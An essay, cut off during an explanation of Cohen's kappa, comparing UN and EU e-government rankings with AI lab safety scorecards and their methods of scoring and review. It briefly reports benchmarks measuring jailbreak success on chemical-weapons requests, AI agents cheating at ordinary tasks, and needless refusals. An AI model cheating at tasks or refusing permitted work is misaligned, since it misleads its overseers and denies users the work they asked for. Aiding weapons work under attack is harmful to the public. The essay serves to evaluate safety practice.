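# What two decades of national e-government rankings suggest about AI lab safety scorecards

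## The two kinds of ranking and how far they resemble each other

A composite index, such as the Human Development Index or a university league table, combines many separate measurements into a single number. Its compilers choose a list of indicators, which are single measured items such as "the portal accepts payments", and find a value for each. They rescale the values to a common range, a step called normalisation, then decide how much each indicator should count and add them up. The total ranks things that have no obvious order, but it hides much of the detail. Suppose that country A offers 90 percent of its services online while only 50 percent of its households have broadband, and that country B has the same two figures the other way round. A plain average gives both countries 70, although A is short of broadband and B is short of online services.

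E-government, which many people now call digital government, means using information technology to publish government information, deliver public services and hear from citizens. For example, people can file a tax return or register a company online. The idea goes back to the 1980s, according to *A Digital Government Model Framework for Sustainable Development*, a chapter by the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA) in the 2024 edition of the UN's ranking. Since 2001, the UN and others have ranked countries by how well they practice e-government.

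AI safety scorecards, which are public documents that grade or rank AI developers on their safety practices, are much newer than national e-government rankings. The best-known scorecard dates from 2024 and, like those rankings, is a composite index or close to one. People who build or read scorecards can therefore draw on about 25 years of experience with e-government rankings, provided that states and AI companies are alike in the respects that matter.

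### The country rankings

The best-known e-government ranking is the United Nations E-Government Survey. UN DESA published the first edition in 2001 and has used the same method, with small revisions, since 2003. The survey ranks countries by the E-Government Development Index (EGDI), an average of three indices that cover online services, telecommunications and human capital (mostly literacy and schooling). A country's rank therefore depends on its phone networks and schools as well as its government's online services.

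UN DESA wanted to give policy planners a point of reference so that a government could follow its own progress and compare itself with its neighbours. The department also reasoned that people would see a UN index as "objectively neutral", free of political bias and commercial interest, though that perception would not make the index neutral. The UN's page on its *E-Government Development Index (EGDI)* describes the index as a rating of governments relative to one another, not an absolute measure of development. The index's editors have also changed their minds about what the number represents. They called it "readiness" in 2004 and 2005, switched to "maturity" in 2008, and dropped that term in 2014 because it suggested an end point.

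The survey comes out every two years (Aquaro, *Launch of the United Nations E-Government Survey 2024*, 2024), and the newest results date from 19 November 2026. UN DESA's theme for this edition was "From Digital Government to Agentic Government", where "agentic" refers to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The survey covers the 193 UN member states and the State of Palestine. Their average EGDI, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose 4.6 percent, from 0.6382 in 2024 to 0.6675 (Xinhua, *Digital government advances worldwide, but gaps persist*, 2026). South Korea ranked first, followed by Denmark and Singapore.

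The UN sorts countries into four groups by score, and 35 of them changed group, 28 upward and seven downward. *联合国调查：全球电子政务水平提升但地区差距明显* (尚, 2026), from Xinhua's Chinese service, reports that 84 countries are now in the top group, for scores above 0.75, with 67 in the second, 33 in the third and ten at the bottom. Xinhua also reported that 1.95 billion people live in countries below the global average, 53.3 million more than in 2024. Because the average rose, a country can improve and still fall below it.

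The European Union's ranking, the eGovernment Benchmark, is produced every year for the European Commission by the consulting firm Capgemini, with Sogeti and the research firm IDC. The 2023 edition was the twentieth, according to Digital Watch's *Capgemini released EU-commissioned eGovernment Benchmark Report 2023*. "Mystery shoppers", who are trained citizens of the countries concerned, visit government websites and fill in a standard questionnaire about what users find there. For the latest edition, *eGovernment Benchmark 2026* (van der Linden, Enzerink and colleagues, 2026), they assessed 14,154 websites in November 2025. They covered 96 services, which the study groups into nine "life events" such as moving house or starting a business.

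This benchmark also has a narrower purpose than the UN's. The EU aims to provide key public services online by 2030, and the benchmark tracks two official measures of progress toward that target. In 2025 people could complete 84.6 percent of the administrative steps for citizens fully online, and 88.6 percent of those for businesses. The average overall score, which also covers qualities such as transparency and ease of use across borders, is lower, at 76.6 out of 100 according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

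Waseda University in Tokyo has published a ranking since fiscal 2005, using ten indicators that range from online services to 5G networks, The Japan Times (2023) reported. The 2023 edition covered 66 "digitally advanced" countries and regions, leaving out most of the world (JST, *World digital government rankings 2023 published by Waseda University*, 2024). The twentieth edition, published in November 2025, placed Britain first and Japan ninth, according to Nippon.com's *Japan Rises to Ninth in World Digital Government Ranking*. A year later, the UN ranked Britain behind at least three other countries and Japan outside the top ten.

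Two older series date from the 2000s. The consulting firm Accenture compared around two dozen countries a year. At Brown University, the political scientist Darrell West and his team began a yearly study in 2001 that tried to cover every country. For the 2007 edition they checked 1,687 government websites in 198 countries, an average of between eight and nine per country, for about two dozen features such as privacy policies, databases and access for disabled users. Brown University's *South Korea Continues to Lead World in Global e-Government* (2007) prints the whole list, and some of it is hard to believe. North Korea shares 30th place with Austria, ahead of Japan and France, and Denmark is 64th. Large blocks of countries tie at 36, 32, 28 or 24 points, probably because the team had very few sites to score in many of them. The year before, Brown University (2006) had announced that South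 Korea had risen from 86th place to first in twelve months. West later moved to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, which published a further edition that Swartz reported on in *Study*.

The Government AI Readiness Index ranks governments and does not measure how safe any company's models are, though its name invites confusion. Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, created it in 2017 to assess how well placed governments were to use AI in their own operations and services, according to its *Government AI Readiness Index 2019* (2019). That edition used the EGDI as one of its inputs, so part of the UN's score, along with any flaws in it, carried over into a second ranking. UN DESA counts such borrowing as evidence of the EGDI's authority and lists other indices that draw on it.

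The eighth edition of the index covers 195 countries with 69 indicators. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) changed its guiding question to how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", which is much broader than running public services. The United States came first. China rose from 23rd to eighth, though Iida, Rahim and colleagues acknowledge that its true position is likely higher because outsiders can see little of what its government does with AI. It is unusual for a ranking to include a warning that a particular position is probably wrong, and more rankings should include one.

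The UN, EU, Waseda and Oxford Insights series are all still running.

### The AI scorecards

AI lab safety scorecards grade frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The scorecard with the most press coverage is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It has had four editions, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. The first covered six companies. The latest covers nine, on 37 indicators in six domains, and a panel of seven outside experts gives the grades. The institute thinks that competition may reward profit over safety, and it publishes the index as a counterweight, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (*AI Safety Index*, 2026).

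The overall results for July 2026 were as follows. The scores run from 0 to 4.3, like an American grade-point average.

| Company | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
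| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not in the index |

Four companies did worse than in December and only Meta did better. The weakest domain was "existential safety", which covers how a company plans to keep far more capable future systems under control. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade there, a D+, and every other company except Google DeepMind failed. The Future of Life Institute notes that the panel worked from evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect anything the companies did later.

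SaferAI, a French non-profit, has produced a narrower rating, which covers only developers' safety frameworks. These are published policies on how a developer identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, a number of companies promised to publish such frameworks, and twelve did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores each one against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The standard is deliberately demanding, but a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

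SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company, write its framework, which then came third, as the report discloses in a footnote. The report has also aged quickly. It scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index and the website AI Lab Watch also come up often. The Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on users. It first appeared in 2023, and its third edition came out in December 2025. Because it scores disclosure, a company with a badly run safety programme could still do well by disclosing everything about it. AI Lab Watch, like the AI Safety Index, scores a wide range of safety practices. It gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead, with 21 percent to Google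 DeepMind's 20.

They explain that they scored only what the frameworks commit a company to do. Meta's framework is more explicit about how it models risks, and Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases that leave the company discretion. AI Lab Watch and the AI Safety Index also count things like published safety research. On this view, the assessments measure different parts of safety practice and complement one another. The explanation is fair, but it gives little help to a reader who wants to know which of the two companies is more careful.

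The newest trackers test the models instead of assessing the companies' documents. Gray Swan, an AI security company, writes its own tests, runs new models through them and publishes a report on each model. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports at its last update, on 2 December 2026. One benchmark measures how often an attacker can get a model to help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. Attackers succeeded 1.4 percent of the time with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent of the time with Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Another benchmark measures how often a model working as an agent cheats at ordinary tasks.

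Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index a day earlier. It combines five evaluations into one score, which makes it a composite index in the strict sense. A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on a test that measured only refusals, so the score also rewards answering harmless requests, though it gives more weight to refusing harmful ones (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026). The first version leaves out subjects on which the right answer is a matter of judgment, such as bias and manipulation. Microsoft and NVIDIA, which both develop models, were partners on the list of risks that Artificial Analysis published alongside the index.

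These two trackers and the AI Safety Index are clearly still being updated. SaferAI's rating is better treated as a snapshot, at least until there is a new round.

### Where the likeness holds

Publishers of both kinds of ranking have no power over those they rank, so they rely on comparison to prompt improvement. UN DESA reports that ministries have used its survey to guide policy and to gain "political leverage" for digital projects at home. The Future of Life Institute hopes that a poor grade will embarrass a company into doing better.

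The two kinds of ranking also share a weakness, which is probably the most useful part of the comparison for someone building a scorecard. Outsiders can count what a government or company displays far more easily than they can find out whether it works. UN assessors mark most features of a government portal as present or absent. Stelling and colleagues say that they assess whether a commitment exists and cannot judge the quality of the process behind it. The EU's mystery shoppers are the closest e-government equivalent of the model testers, since both try out the product. The resemblance is loose, though, because the shoppers follow a service as ordinary users, while many of Gray Swan's tests imitate an attacker.

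The EGDI rates countries against one another, whereas the AI Safety Index panel grades companies against absolute standards, according to the Future of Life Institute. Every company can therefore fail at once, and six of the nine failed in existential safety.

The UN survey covers every member state, and a government that would prefer not to appear still has public websites for the assessors to read. AI companies can stay out of some ratings by not publishing a safety framework. Six that had promised one in Seoul never published it, among them Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai). Alibaba and DeepSeek made no promise and published nothing. SaferAI's rating omits these four companies because they had no framework to score, so a reader of its table would not learn that they had done less than Cohere, which came last. The AI Safety Index includes all four and counts the lack of a framework against them.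 The choice between these two treatments has no real precedent in the UN survey, and it matters a great deal when it affects four of nine companies.

The table sets out the differences that decide whether a lesson from the country rankings carries over.

| | Country rankings | AI scorecards | Effect on the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the field | 194 countries in the UN survey, 27 in the EU benchmark | Nine companies in the AI Safety Index, twelve in SaferAI's rating | Statistical checks that need many cases work for countries and hardly at all for companies |
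| Time between editions | Two years for the UN, one for the EU | About half a year for the AI Safety Index; Gray Swan adds results as models come out | Errors do not stand for as long, but there is less time to test a change of method |
| Publisher | Official bodies, to which the ranked states themselves belong | Non-profits, a university and companies | A scorecard cannot borrow the standing of the UN and has to earn trust through its method |
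| Commercial rivalry | Governments seldom compete for the same users | Developers sell competing products | Disclosure can cost a company business, and a good grade can serve as advertising |
| Freedom to refuse | A state cannot leave the UN survey, and its websites are public | A company can skip the survey or publish no framework | The scorer needs a rule for missing evidence, which may hide good practice or bad |

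## Choosing what to measure

E-government rankings rest mostly on supply-side indicators, which record what a government offers or publishes, not whether anyone uses it or whether it works. Researchers have complained about this for more than twenty years. One such indicator is whether a government's website has a search box, which anyone with a browser can check in a minute. Finding out whether the website has made it easier to claim a pension takes interviews, official records and a good deal of money.

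### What the critics said

Janssen, Rotthier and Snijkers (2004) analysed 18 international comparisons of e-government and asked whether governments had any use for them. They saw plenty of information about performance, but it did not necessarily match what governments needed, and they warned against using the results in policy without reflection. Their argument concerns the supply of rankings, but this is connected to the supply of online services, because anyone who publishes an annual ranking needs data that will be available every year, and government websites always provide it.

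*Benchmarking eGovernment*, Heeks's 2006 guide for people who plan or use benchmarking studies, separates the choice of what to benchmark from the choice of method. The accompanying study questions refer to a value chain, which runs from a government's preparations, through the systems it builds and people's use of them, to some public benefit. One exercise is to trace this chain for a real application and choose indicators for it. Another is to explain why so many studies cover only the web services that national governments provide to citizens. Such studies miss the work of local governments and the work that ministries do for each other.

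Bannister (2007) asked what the benchmarks purport to measure, how far they agree with one another, how much credence their readers give them, and whether their effect on e-government might even be negative. Salem (2007), in *Benchmarking the e‐government bulldozer*, reviewed 44 reports from 2000 to 2006 and compared ten established benchmarks in detail. The article's subtitle, "beyond measuring the tread marks", sums up the complaint, since tread marks prove that a bulldozer has passed but not that it did anything useful.

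*Weaknesses of the E-Government Development Index* (Kabbar and Dell, 2013) criticised only the UN's index. By 2020 there was enough such criticism for Skargren to publish a critical review of it, "What is the point of benchmarking e-government?" Durkiewicz's 2025 doctoral thesis from Gdańsk, *Digital Government Value Logic*, argues that none of the recognised country benchmarks explicitly covers how digital government produces value for the public, and that most give "static, context-free snapshots" of arbitrarily chosen aspects.

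Rüdiger Schwarz, who was studying e-government in Kenya, explained in *Stop counting, start thinking!* (2016), a blog post for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, that online services are easier to count than people's willingness to use them. He also objected that one indicator can mean different things in different places. The UN gives a digital land registry the same importance everywhere. An online registry is mainly a convenience where a paper one already works, but where ownership is often in dispute, a registry that people trust may be among the most valuable things a government can put online. In India, according to Schwarz, 70 percent of court cases involve land disputes.

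ITBusiness.ca reported a smaller example from a panel discussion, where a speaker named Butler complained about a benchmark question on hospital appointments. The question was meaningless for Ireland because patients there do not book their own. Butler added that benchmarks "have considerable potency to beat you up", which may explain the objection to a single question.

### The case for counting features

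Compilers have a good answer to much of this. The UN's Online Services Index (OSI), the one-third of the EGDI that scores government websites, had 183 questions in 2024, most of them yes-or-no, according to the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024 Technical Appendix* (2024). Two assessors will usually agree on whether a portal has live chat, and a government that disputes the answer can point to the page. Governments also learn which features they lack. To measure use or benefit instead, the UN would need surveys in 193 countries, and differences in how each country ran its survey might well be larger than the real differences between countries.

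One drawback of measuring what lies behind a government website is that it can depend on candid self-assessment. For *Measuring and Benchmarking the Back-end of E-Government*, people from 15 Dutch initiatives assessed their own organisation and technology in a group session. Outsiders could not have seen most of this, and the session helped participants find things to improve. But it worked because they had little to lose by being frank. If a published rank had depended on their answers, they would have had a strong incentive to rate themselves too highly.

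Even Schwarz thinks the rankings are useful as raw material, and credits the UN's index with drawing attention to the spread of open data portals. That defence holds only if the publisher presents the ranking as a list of what governments offer, rather than giving it a more ambitious name.

### Twenty services, and a test of literacy without people

The first EU benchmark measured only how many of 20 basic public services each country had put online. The member states agreed on the list in 2001, with twelve services for citizens and eight for businesses. It included income tax returns, car registration and public procurement. Ministers could understand the count and act on it, but by 2006 almost 90 percent of the services were online, so the count had little room left to rise.

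The count did not measure how many people used each service. In 2004, when governments had already put most of the listed services online, just under half of Europeans with internet access were visiting government websites. The count also did not cover what happened after a citizen submitted a form. In principle, a tax return could count as fully online even if an official printed it out and typed it in again.

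The UN's 2024 survey has a worse case. A third of the EGDI is a human capital index, which until then combined four statistics from UNESCO, the UN's education agency: adult literacy, school enrolment, and expected and average years of schooling. In 2024 UN DESA added a fifth, equally weighted component and called it e-government literacy. The UN defines it as the ability of the whole population, "especially vulnerable groups", to take full advantage of online services and opportunities to participate.

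That would be well worth knowing. But UN DESA did not test or survey anybody. It took the scores from its assessments of national portals, where it looked for features such as:

- an internal search function, user guidance and live chat with a person;
- a privacy policy and links to social networks;
- digital identity management and personalised services;
- descriptions of open data sets;
- ways for citizens to help design services in health, education and four other fields;
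- help with free internet access, and access to physical spaces.

None of these is a skill. If two countries had identical portals, their scores for e-government literacy would be the same, even if nearly every adult in one could file a tax return online and few in the other could. Live chat and clear guidance do help people who lack skills, but that is a reason to count them as online services.

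The Online Services Index (OSI) already gives credit for letting citizens help design services, as part of its measure of participation, so a government that does so appears to gain twice. The weighting also shifts the whole E-Government Development Index (EGDI) toward websites. A fifth of a third is a fifteenth, and adding that to the OSI's third means that portal features account, on paper, for two fifths of the EGDI.

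An expert group had proposed measuring e-government literacy along with the quality and cost of connections. Comparable data on skills probably does not exist for 193 countries, whereas UN DESA already had the portal data. In another change in 2024, UN DESA dropped fixed broadband subscriptions from the telecommunications index because reliable figures had become hard to collect. It added affordability instead, measured as the price of mobile and fixed broadband as a share of national income. Like the portal data, affordability is a substitute, but its name accurately describes what it measures.

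The e-government literacy score lacks validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what it claims to measure. The people compiling an index can catch most such failures before publication by writing down what an assessor must observe to award the point, then naming the indicator after that. "Support features on the national portal" would have been an accurate name for the literacy score.

### What the AI scorecards count

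Compilers of AI scorecards work under the same constraint. The Future of Life Institute says it designed its indicators around what companies disclose, and concentrated on points where it could find meaningful differences between them. Few practices matter more than protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, from theft. But the institute's AI Safety Index does not score how much companies spend on this, because they rarely publish the information.

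The indicators that remain fall into four kinds, depending on what a scorer has to see:

- **Existence:** the company has published a document, signed a pledge or made a public statement.
- **Document quality:** the contents of a document meet some standard.
- **Practice:** there is evidence that the company does something, such as letting outsiders test a model before release.
- **Model test:** somebody has run the model on a set of tasks and recorded how it behaved.

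Going by the institute's one-line definitions, the 37 indicators in the July 2026 edition divide like this.

| Domain | Existence | Document quality | Practice | Model test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Current harms | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Existential safety | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
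| Information sharing | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| **All** | **9** | **8** | **16** | **4** | **37** |

Some of the placements are arguable. The indicators on reporting serious incidents and on military use are both listed under practice, although the first also covers promises and the second also covers the policies that govern military contracts. The table also doesn't show the indicators' weights, because each reviewer on the panel decides how much an indicator matters within its domain. Still, 17 of the 37 indicators concern documents, pledges and statements, and only four come from testing a model.

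### Documents and signatures

Most of the existence indicators are about information sharing. They cover whether a company publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives a model) and a specification of how the model should behave. They also cover whether it reported to the G7 under the Hiroshima process, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, took part in the Seoul commitments on safety frameworks and answered the institute's survey. Two more cover whether its leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. The ninth, in the governance domain, covers how open the company is about its whistleblowing system.

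Indicators like these are easy to check and hard to dispute. They can also show large differences between companies. Only Anthropic publishes both its system prompts and a behaviour specification, and six of the nine companies publish neither. But a signature is not evidence of what the signatory does next. The statement on superintelligence is an odd indicator because endorsing it shows agreement with a policy rather than a safety practice. A company could run an excellent safety programme and still think the proposed prohibition is a mistake.

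Giving credit for signed commitments can also make a grade less informative. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no safety framework, yet each got a D- in the domain that evaluates frameworks. The Future of Life Institute attributes this to their signed commitments and dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and got a D, only one step higher, so a reader who saw only the grades would think the three companies had done much the same thing.

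Judging a document's contents takes more work. SaferAI's rating consists entirely of such judgments, with 65 criteria for what a safety framework should commit a company to do. One criterion is whether the company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area, such as an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks or a number of deaths for biological weapons. Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. No company committed to a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. The researchers also marked down phrases such as "may consider", because nobody can hold a company to them.

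An earlier version of the rating, from 2024, used everything a company published, including research papers and model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results). Stelling and colleagues narrowed it to frameworks partly because large companies publish more and could have gained from volume alone, and partly because model cards vary too much in detail to score consistently. They also reasoned that a model card may record something the company did once, while a framework commits the company to keep doing it. For example, Anthropic described open-ended "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) in a 2022 paper, but if the company's current framework omits the practice, an outsider cannot know whether it continues.

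Unlike a government portal feature such as a search box, a safety framework binds the company that wrote it, at least morally and to some extent legally. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Scoring the text of a framework is therefore more worthwhile than the e-government critique suggests.

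The text can still mislead, because a company may promise the right process but design it badly. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a developer that scores well for setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but sets them too high to catch anything before release. A company may also break its promise. xAI, for example, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. A draft of the framework had included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, omitted them. Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations were above the draft's limits.

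The AI Safety Index covers the same subject with four indicators, which follow SaferAI's headings of identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. SaferAI also supplied the underlying evidence, though the institute's panel did its own grading. The two scorecards are therefore less independent than they look. If SaferAI's scheme leaves out something important, a reader who compares the two will probably not notice.

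### Model tests

Four indicators in the AI Safety Index are public benchmarks maintained by academic groups and the non-profit Center for AI Safety. Together they cover fairness, resistance to harmful requests, conformity with regulations and company policies, and honesty under pressure. The trackers from Gray Swan and Artificial Analysis consist entirely of model tests, which measure misuse, cheating and needless refusal.

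The great advantage of a test is that the tester does not have to take a company's word for the result. A developer cannot raise its score by writing a better policy, and one that has published no policy still gets a score if testers can use its model. Tests are the closest the AI scorecards come to what critics of e-government rankings wanted, because testers look at how the product works.

However, each result applies only to one version of one model under the tester's conditions. The institute's grading sheets cover GPT-5.5, but by December Gray Swan was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra. Tests also don't measure anything about the company, such as who can stop a release or what happens to a model before the public gets it. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A tester who first gets access on release day cannot examine that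 period.

A company can also do well on tests and still cause serious harm. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality". They rated OpenAI among the strongest performers but pointed to a lawsuit over a user's suicide, in which the family alleges that the company removed safeguards over time. The institute advises readers to treat the benchmarks as a minimum. In the July edition, it added two indicators to the same domain, one on major safety incidents and how the company responded, and one on military use.

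### Evidence of practice

Practice is the largest group in the AI Safety Index and the one most open to misreading. Besides incidents and military use, it covers:

- testing for dangerous capabilities, experiments on how far a model helps people do harm, independent review of safety evaluations, outside testing before release, and rewards for people who report flaws;
- protection of safeguards against later retraining, watermarking of AI output, and user privacy;
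- monitoring of models inside the company, safety research, and support for outside researchers;
- the treatment of employees who raise concerns, incident reporting, and conduct toward proposed legislation.

This makes the index look much less like a supply-side ranking than the OSI, but the difference is smaller once its sources are considered. For dangerous-capability testing, the Future of Life Institute drew on model cards, which the companies write. Its sheet on biological and chemical risk has long summaries for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but only "Not Mentioned" for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. A company that tested carefully and published nothing would get the same entry as one that never tested. The institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful.

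A more accurate name for such indicators would be "reported practice", and a compiler could separate them from indicators backed by evidence from outside the company. Some of that evidence comes from court records and journalism. These sources are biased in their own way, because a company with hundreds of millions of users and heavy press coverage will probably have more incidents on record than an obscure one, even if its products are safer.

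The index's treatment of whistleblowing is the best model for a new scorecard, because it covers one subject with three indicators: how open the company is about its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well for quality, based on details the company supplied or published elsewhere. But the reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. They found a similar mismatch between policy and record at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud.

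The third indicator produced almost no information about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation at these companies. A lack of reports could mean that a company treats its critics well or that its employees are afraid to speak.

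## Gathering the evidence and scoring it

### Two researchers for every country

UN DESA recruited 261 online researchers, 215 of them first-time volunteers, to score the websites of 193 countries for the United Nations' *E-Government Survey 2024* (2024). The researchers came from 127 countries and together spoke 67 languages. The survey's technical appendix describes what they did.

Each recruit attended introductory sessions and completed two mock assessments, one of a national portal and one of a city's. UN DESA then assigned every country to two researchers who could read at least one of its official languages. They worked independently, used only government sources and were told not to share their findings with anyone, including the country's officials. For most of the 183 questions, a country got 1 point if an ordinary user could readily find the feature and 0 otherwise. For questions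 about transactions, it got 0 if nothing was online, 1 if the user could read about the service but had to finish offline, and 2 if the user could complete the whole transaction online, including payment.

The assessment software then compared the two sets of answers. The share that differed decided what happened next:

- Under 20 percent, the two researchers discussed their differences and tried to agree. If they failed, a UN DESA reviewer took over.
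- Between 20 and 50 percent, the software sent the assessment back and both researchers did it again.
- Over 50 percent, the software disqualified the assessment. A UN DESA reviewer looked into the country and decided whether to assign a new pair.

A senior reviewer then cross-checked the result.

Having two people search the same website independently is a good way to catch oversights, but the thresholds are looser than they look. On 183 questions, 20 percent is about 36 answers, which is a lot for two volunteers to settle between themselves. The software disqualifies a pair only when they agree less often than two people answering yes-or-no questions at random, who would agree on about half of them.

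### Checks that favour the expected answer

After the reviews, UN DESA ran more than a dozen further checks and recalculations. Staff compared the data with historical patterns, "fine-tuned" the questions to "stabilize the data set", and calculated the scores. They sent outliers back for more review, investigated countries with a large rise or fall, rechecked a random subset of questions and web addresses, and compared the results with other international benchmarks. Before the final calculation, they rechecked every country moving from one score group to another.

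Checks like these catch mistakes. They might have prompted Brown University's team to look again before announcing that South Korea had climbed from 86th place to first in a year.

Reviews can also pull results toward what the compilers expect, because only surprising scores get a second look. Suppose that country A's services have deteriorated, so that its true score has dropped from 80 to 70, but its researchers miss this and record 80. That matches the previous edition, so nobody investigates. Country B has improved from 50 to 65, and its researchers correctly record 65. Reviewers notice the jump, recheck the answers for mistakes, and change a few doubtful ones from yes to no. Both published scores end up too close to the previous edition's. Nobody has acted in bad faith, and each correction may be defensible on its own.

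Comparing scores with other benchmarks has a similar effect. If UN DESA revises a score because it differs from the score in another ranking, later agreement between the two rankings is no longer independent evidence that either is accurate.

The fine-tuning is harder to judge, because the United Nations does not explain which questions changed or how. Clarifying an ambiguous question for every country would be harmless, but dropping one because its answers looked odd would change the measure after seeing the results. A compiler can limit the damage by rechecking some ordinary-looking scores as thoroughly as the outliers, then publishing how many scores changed at each stage and in which direction. UN DESA does recheck scores at random, but its account of the process does not include these counts.

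UN DESA also sends governments a Member States Questionnaire, which asks for the addresses of their main websites and for information on laws, strategies and policies that a website may not show. For the 2024 edition, 110 countries answered, or 57 percent of the membership, and the United Nations reports that participation has been falling. The size of the fall is unclear, because the appendix's figure of 155 countries "since 2022" may be a running total over two editions. Cities had a lower response rate, with 51 of 193 answering their version.

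These answers can affect scores. UN DESA uses them for what it calls "compensation" when it rechecks outliers and random questions. This seems to mean that a government's answer can make up for a feature the researchers missed. If so, the 83 countries that did not respond had one fewer chance to get an error corrected.

### One set of evidence, seven reviewers

The AI Safety Index divides the work differently, with staff at the Future of Life Institute gathering the evidence and a panel grading it. For the July 2026 edition, the staff drew on company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports, preferring what the companies had published. On 20 April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the companies had about six weeks to reply. That same day they sent the panel grading sheets,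 which set out the evidence on each indicator for each company and highlight the survey answers.

The seven reviewers graded only the domains in their own fields. For current harms, for example, a reviewer read the evidence on all nine indicators, compared it with a scale of absolute standards, and gave each company a single letter grade for the whole domain. Reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator and whether to explain their grades in writing. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores. It publishes the averages and some of the comments but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential.

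So the UN has two people search for the evidence separately, while the institute has several people judge the same evidence. Averaging evens out a harsh or lenient reviewer, but it doesn't help if staff missed an important document, because everyone on the panel worked from the same sheets. The institute publishes the sheets, so a company or a careful reader can spot an omission afterwards. A second check would also help with the write-up, because the July report gives OpenAI's overall grade as C in its table and C+ in the text.

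Grading a whole domain at once lets an expert consider related facts together, such as a good whistleblowing policy and a record of retaliation. But it also allows an indicator to count for one company and not for another, as may have happened with military use. The July report describes Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversing earlier bans on military work, and xAI and Mistral actively seeking defence partnerships. Yet according to the Future of Life Institute, reviewers explicitly weighed the subject only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the others without recording it, but readers can't tell.

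That could not happen in SaferAI's rating of safety frameworks, where every company gets a score on every criterion. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies on 65 criteria, which made 780 scores. Each score was 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A framework that does not mention a criterion's subject gets 0, one that barely acknowledges it gets 10, and one that covers it in decent detail but with important gaps gets 50. The levels are closer together at the ends of the scale because the researchers thought that distinguishing no mention from a minimal one takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts.

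For each score, they published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement. This came to over 100,000 words of commentary on just over 100 pages of frameworks. A company that disagrees with a score can point to the sentence it thinks SaferAI misread, which is much harder when the grade is a C for a whole domain.

The way SaferAI divided the scoring could distort comparisons between dimensions. One researcher did the first round of scoring for three of the four dimensions (identifying risks, analysing them and treating them), and a second researcher did governance. Two more then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies. If one of the first scorers was strict, all 12 companies would lose points alike on the dimensions that person scored, which would hardly affect the companies' order but would make those dimensions look weaker. A company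 that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent for governance and between 39 and 54 percent for each of the other three. Stelling and colleagues suggest this is because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still under development. That is plausible, but the second researcher may simply have been more generous.

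### How far the scorers agree

Counting the questions on which two scorers gave the same answer can be a misleading way to measure agreement when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose two researchers look for 100 features on a poorly developed portal. Each finds 20, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 80 questions, but 70 of those agreements concern features that neither of them found. If each had said yes to 20 questions picked at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, with 4 shared yeses and 64 shared noes.

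Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

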